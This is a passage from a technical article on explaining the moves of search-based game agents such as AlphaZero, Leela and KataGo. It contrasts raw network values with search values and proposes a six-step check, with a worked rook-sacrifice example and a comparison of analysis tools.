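The researchers kept only concepts that another AI agent could learn from examples and that seemed absent from human games. After four grandmasters studied positions illustrating these concepts, they appeared to find AlphaZero's moves more often. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also reports strengthening concepts inside the network and measuring the effect on the policy output, without search.

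These tests show that people and networks can learn the concepts, but not that the searching agent would have played differently without those concepts. Schut and colleagues make a related distinction. The mathematical reason for the preferred line is that it has the best action value at each step, but there may be many conceptual explanations of why.

### Saliency maps and commentary

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that matter most to an output. One way to make one for a board game is to remove a piece, rerun the calculation and record how much the output changes. The map explains only the output that was recalculated. Suppose removing a knight lowers the root's raw value by 0.40, but a new search finds another defence and the best move's action value falls by only 0.05. The knight would therefore look much more important on a map of the raw value than on a map of the action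 value.

McGrath and colleagues describe focused feature saliency, a method that highlights the pieces that matter most to the selected move. Its developers gave chess puzzles to players rated between 1600 and 2000, along with saliency maps from several methods. The players' accuracy and solving time differed significantly between methods. This test measures how useful the maps are to people, but a map could help someone solve a puzzle without showing why an agent chose its move. A map that looks convincing is weak evidence too, since McGrath and colleagues cite another study in which maps from trained and untrained networks looked the same.

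McGrath and colleagues mention a system that learned to write move-by-move commentary from posts on internet forums. Such commentary can resemble what people write about similar moves without reflecting any engine's calculations. DecodeChess, a commercial program, works from a chess engine's search tree and mentions a concept only if it provably affects the course of the game. This comes closer to explaining why a move was chosen, but only for the engine that built the tree. McGrath and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AlphaZero's search but leave it to future work.

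### Does explaining the raw values explain the agent?

A defender of raw-value explanations could object that the search only averages the network's value estimates and the results of any finished games it reaches. On this view, anyone who understands the value output already understands the agent.

The objection holds for general findings. If a network undervalues fortresses, it will undervalue them throughout the tree, and the search value will be less accurate. But an explanation of the root's raw value concerns one position, while the search value averages the raw values of many others.

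To see the difference, suppose the raw value were an exact weighted sum of two concepts, 0.3 × material + 0.4 × king safety, both measured from the root player's perspective. The average of the values below a move would then depend only on the average material and king safety of the positions searched there:

| | Material | King safety | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.30 |
| Average position below move A | −1.4 | +1.5 | +0.18 |
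| Average position below move B | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.18 |

The root's raw value is negative because the player is behind in material, but that doesn't explain why the agent prefers A to B. It prefers A because of king safety, which adds 0.60 to A's action value relative to B's. Material subtracts 0.24, leaving A ahead by 0.36. A real network isn't linear, so average concept scores would explain the preference only approximately, but they would at least describe the positions that the search compared.

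The objection also leaves out the prior and the visit counts, which determine which positions enter the average. Two agents with identical value outputs but different priors can search different positions and choose different moves. When Sandmann and colleagues changed only Leela's priors, small searches solved many more of the forgotten puzzles.

### A check that anyone can run

The following procedure tests whether an explanation cites the right number. The first four steps use an engine's ordinary output, and the last two require changing the engine's code.

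1. **Fix the conditions.** Record the network version and settings, turn off random exploration and start with an empty tree. Load the whole game instead of just the current position, because AlphaZero's usual input includes the last eight positions.
2. **Log the raw numbers.** Record v(s), the prior of each move and the raw value of each child position, with its sign changed to the root player's perspective. If a move ends the game, use the exact result.
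3. **Search with several budgets.** Record N and Q for every move, and the root's search value, after perhaps 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulations.
4. **Look for disagreements.** For level disagreement, compare v(s) with the root's search value and each child's raw value with its Q. For ranking disagreement, compare the move with the best child raw value with the move that has the most visits. Set a threshold in advance, such as 0.10, so that trivial differences don't count.
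5. **Change the value at the root only.** Replace v(s) with −1, then 0, then +1, and repeat the search each time with everything else unchanged.
6. **Change the values throughout the tree.** Make the value output return 0 for every position while keeping the priors. Zero is the only constant that means the same to both players, since any other number changes sign at each turn. Then restore the values and change only those below the chosen move.

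An explanation should cite the network version because separate training runs can produce different preferences. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. The network's prior for the knight move to f6 was 92.8 and 88.9 per cent in two runs, but 5.5 and 7.7 per cent in the other two.

*Python Chess and TSCP* (Ferdy, 2019) gives Leela console commands for step 2. Setting the option VerboseMoveStats to true and then entering "go nodes 0" shows the network's output before any search. With other engines, the user can play each legal move in turn and request an evaluation without search.

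Step 3 needs several search budgets because a longer search can abandon a correct move, as Husna and Müller found with KataGo. Repeating the unaltered search a few times before step 5 also helps, since an engine that uses several processor threads may change its move from one run to the next.

Each result supports a different kind of claim:

| Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| The root's raw value | "The network first judged the position as nearly lost." |
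| The highest prior | "The network's first choice was move A." |
| The child position with the best raw value | "Before the search, the network rated the position after move A highest." |
| The action value of the chosen move | "After the search, the agent's estimate for move A was +0.40." |
| Changing only the root's value changes the move | "With this budget, the network's first judgment of the position affected the choice." |
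| Changing the values below the chosen move changes the move | "The agent played this because of how the network rated the positions after it." |

If the move stays the same in step 6, the values may still have favoured it. The prior and the values may each have been enough to select the move, in which case removing one makes no difference. The explanation should then mention both.

A claim about a feature of the board, such as "because the king was exposed", needs further evidence. Testing it requires removing the feature's influence on the values of the searched positions and checking whether the move changes. This is difficult because chess concepts are hard to change separately. In an example from McGrath and colleagues, a queen shields its king from attack, so moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem,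 but it may push the network into a state that never occurs in normal play.

### Applying the check to DsaGi

In DsaGi, the raw value is −0.679 at the root and +0.977 after the winning rook sacrifice, while the policy gives the highest probability to a rook move to f1. Once the search has found the sacrifice, the root's search value differs greatly from its raw value, which is a level disagreement. The search and the raw values still rank the same move first, so there is no ranking disagreement, because the sacrifice leads to the child position with the best raw value.

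The table shows steps 5 and 6, worked out by hand for the same simplified search as before, with Leela's rule for untried moves. Black plays the move with the most visits, and no simulation reaches the end of the game.

| Change to the values | Move after 10 simulations | Move after 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rook to f1 | Sacrifice |
| Root set to −1 | Rook to f1 | Sacrifice |
| Root set to 0 | Rook to f1 | Sacrifice |
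| Root set to +1 | Sacrifice | Sacrifice |
| First position after the sacrifice set to −0.679 | Rook to f1 | Sacrifice |
| All positions below the sacrifice set to −0.679 | Rook to f1 | Another move |
| All positions set to 0 | Rook to f1 | Rook to f1 |

After 100 simulations, the root's raw value doesn't affect the move, even when it is at either end of the scale. A single wrong evaluation just after the sacrifice doesn't change the move either, because the search soon returns to the sacrifice and reaches the high values deeper in the tree. The move changes only when the low value applies to the whole branch, or when the value output is the same everywhere and only the priors guide the search.

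Here is a tempting explanation of the sacrifice beside a corrected one:

| Wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|
| "Leela gave up a rook because it judged its position as nearly lost and had little to lose." | "The network first judged the position as nearly lost and preferred to move the rook to f1. Leela gave up the rook because the network rated the positions after the sacrifice as almost certainly won, and the search gave them most of its visits." |

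The first explanation quotes the root's raw value correctly, but it is wrong to say that the move was chosen "because" of that value. With ten simulations, the root's value can affect the choice through the starting value of untried moves, but here the network's low value for the position delayed the sacrifice rather than favoring it.

The corrected explanation doesn't identify what the network responded to in the positions after the sacrifice, such as the material Black wins back or the exposed white king. Identifying this would require a concept analysis of those positions rather than the root.

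### Tools that show both values

Some programs already display most of the numbers needed for the first four steps. AutoGo, a Go program people can play against online, has a teacher mode that shows its analysis on the board. The user can choose between four displays for the top moves: the win probability after search, the prior, the raw win probability of the position after each move, and how deeply the search explored the move. According to the accompanying text, if the two win probabilities differ, search has raised or lowered the program's "gut instinct" about the move.

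Docs.rs' *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, the documentation for a program that connects to KataGo, lists the fields in KataGo's machine-readable analysis output. For the root position, the output gives the win rate after search, the network's raw win rate, and the network's prediction of its own short-term error. For each move, it gives a prior, a visit count, a win rate after search, and a "play selection value", which KataGo uses to rank the moves. The play selection value is the most direct number to cite when explaining why a move ranked first.

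The two tools leave different gaps:

| Number | AutoGo's teacher mode | KataGo's analysis output |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value of the root | Not shown | Yes |
| Raw value after each move | Yes, for the top moves | Not shown |
| Prior of each move | Yes, for the top moves | Yes |
| Visits to each move | Not shown | Yes |
| Search value of the root | Not shown | Yes |
| Search value of each move | Yes, for the top moves | Yes |

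AutoGo is therefore better for finding ranking disagreements, while KataGo is better for finding level disagreements at the root. A KataGo user can get the missing raw value for each move by requesting a separate analysis of the position after it, since the root information for that position includes the value. AutoGo shows only one display at a time, so the user must switch between displays to compare the raw and search values. Both tools give win probabilities from 0 to 1, and a difference of 0.10 on that scale equals 0.20 on the scale from −1 to +1.

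### How often raw-value explanations mislead

Neither McGrath et al. nor Schut et al. measured how often an explanation based on the raw value gives the wrong reason for a move. The studies that compare values before and after search did not test explanations either. The error rate would also depend on the explanation's claims.

Some explanations use the root's raw value as the agent's evaluation of its position. These explanations mislead when the level disagreement is large, as it is in many forgotten puzzles. How often this happens in ordinary games is still unknown.

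Explanations that instead cite the root's raw value as the cause of the move are probably wrong far more often, even when the raw and search values agree. The root's raw value affects the choice only indirectly, and mainly in short searches.

Researchers could measure both rates by running the six steps on random positions from ordinary games. The first rate would be the share of positions in which v(s) differs from the root's search value by more than the threshold. The second would be the share in which changing the values below the chosen move changes the move but changing v(s) does not. In the remaining positions, either v(s) affected the choice, or the agent would have played the same move whatever the network's values below it.
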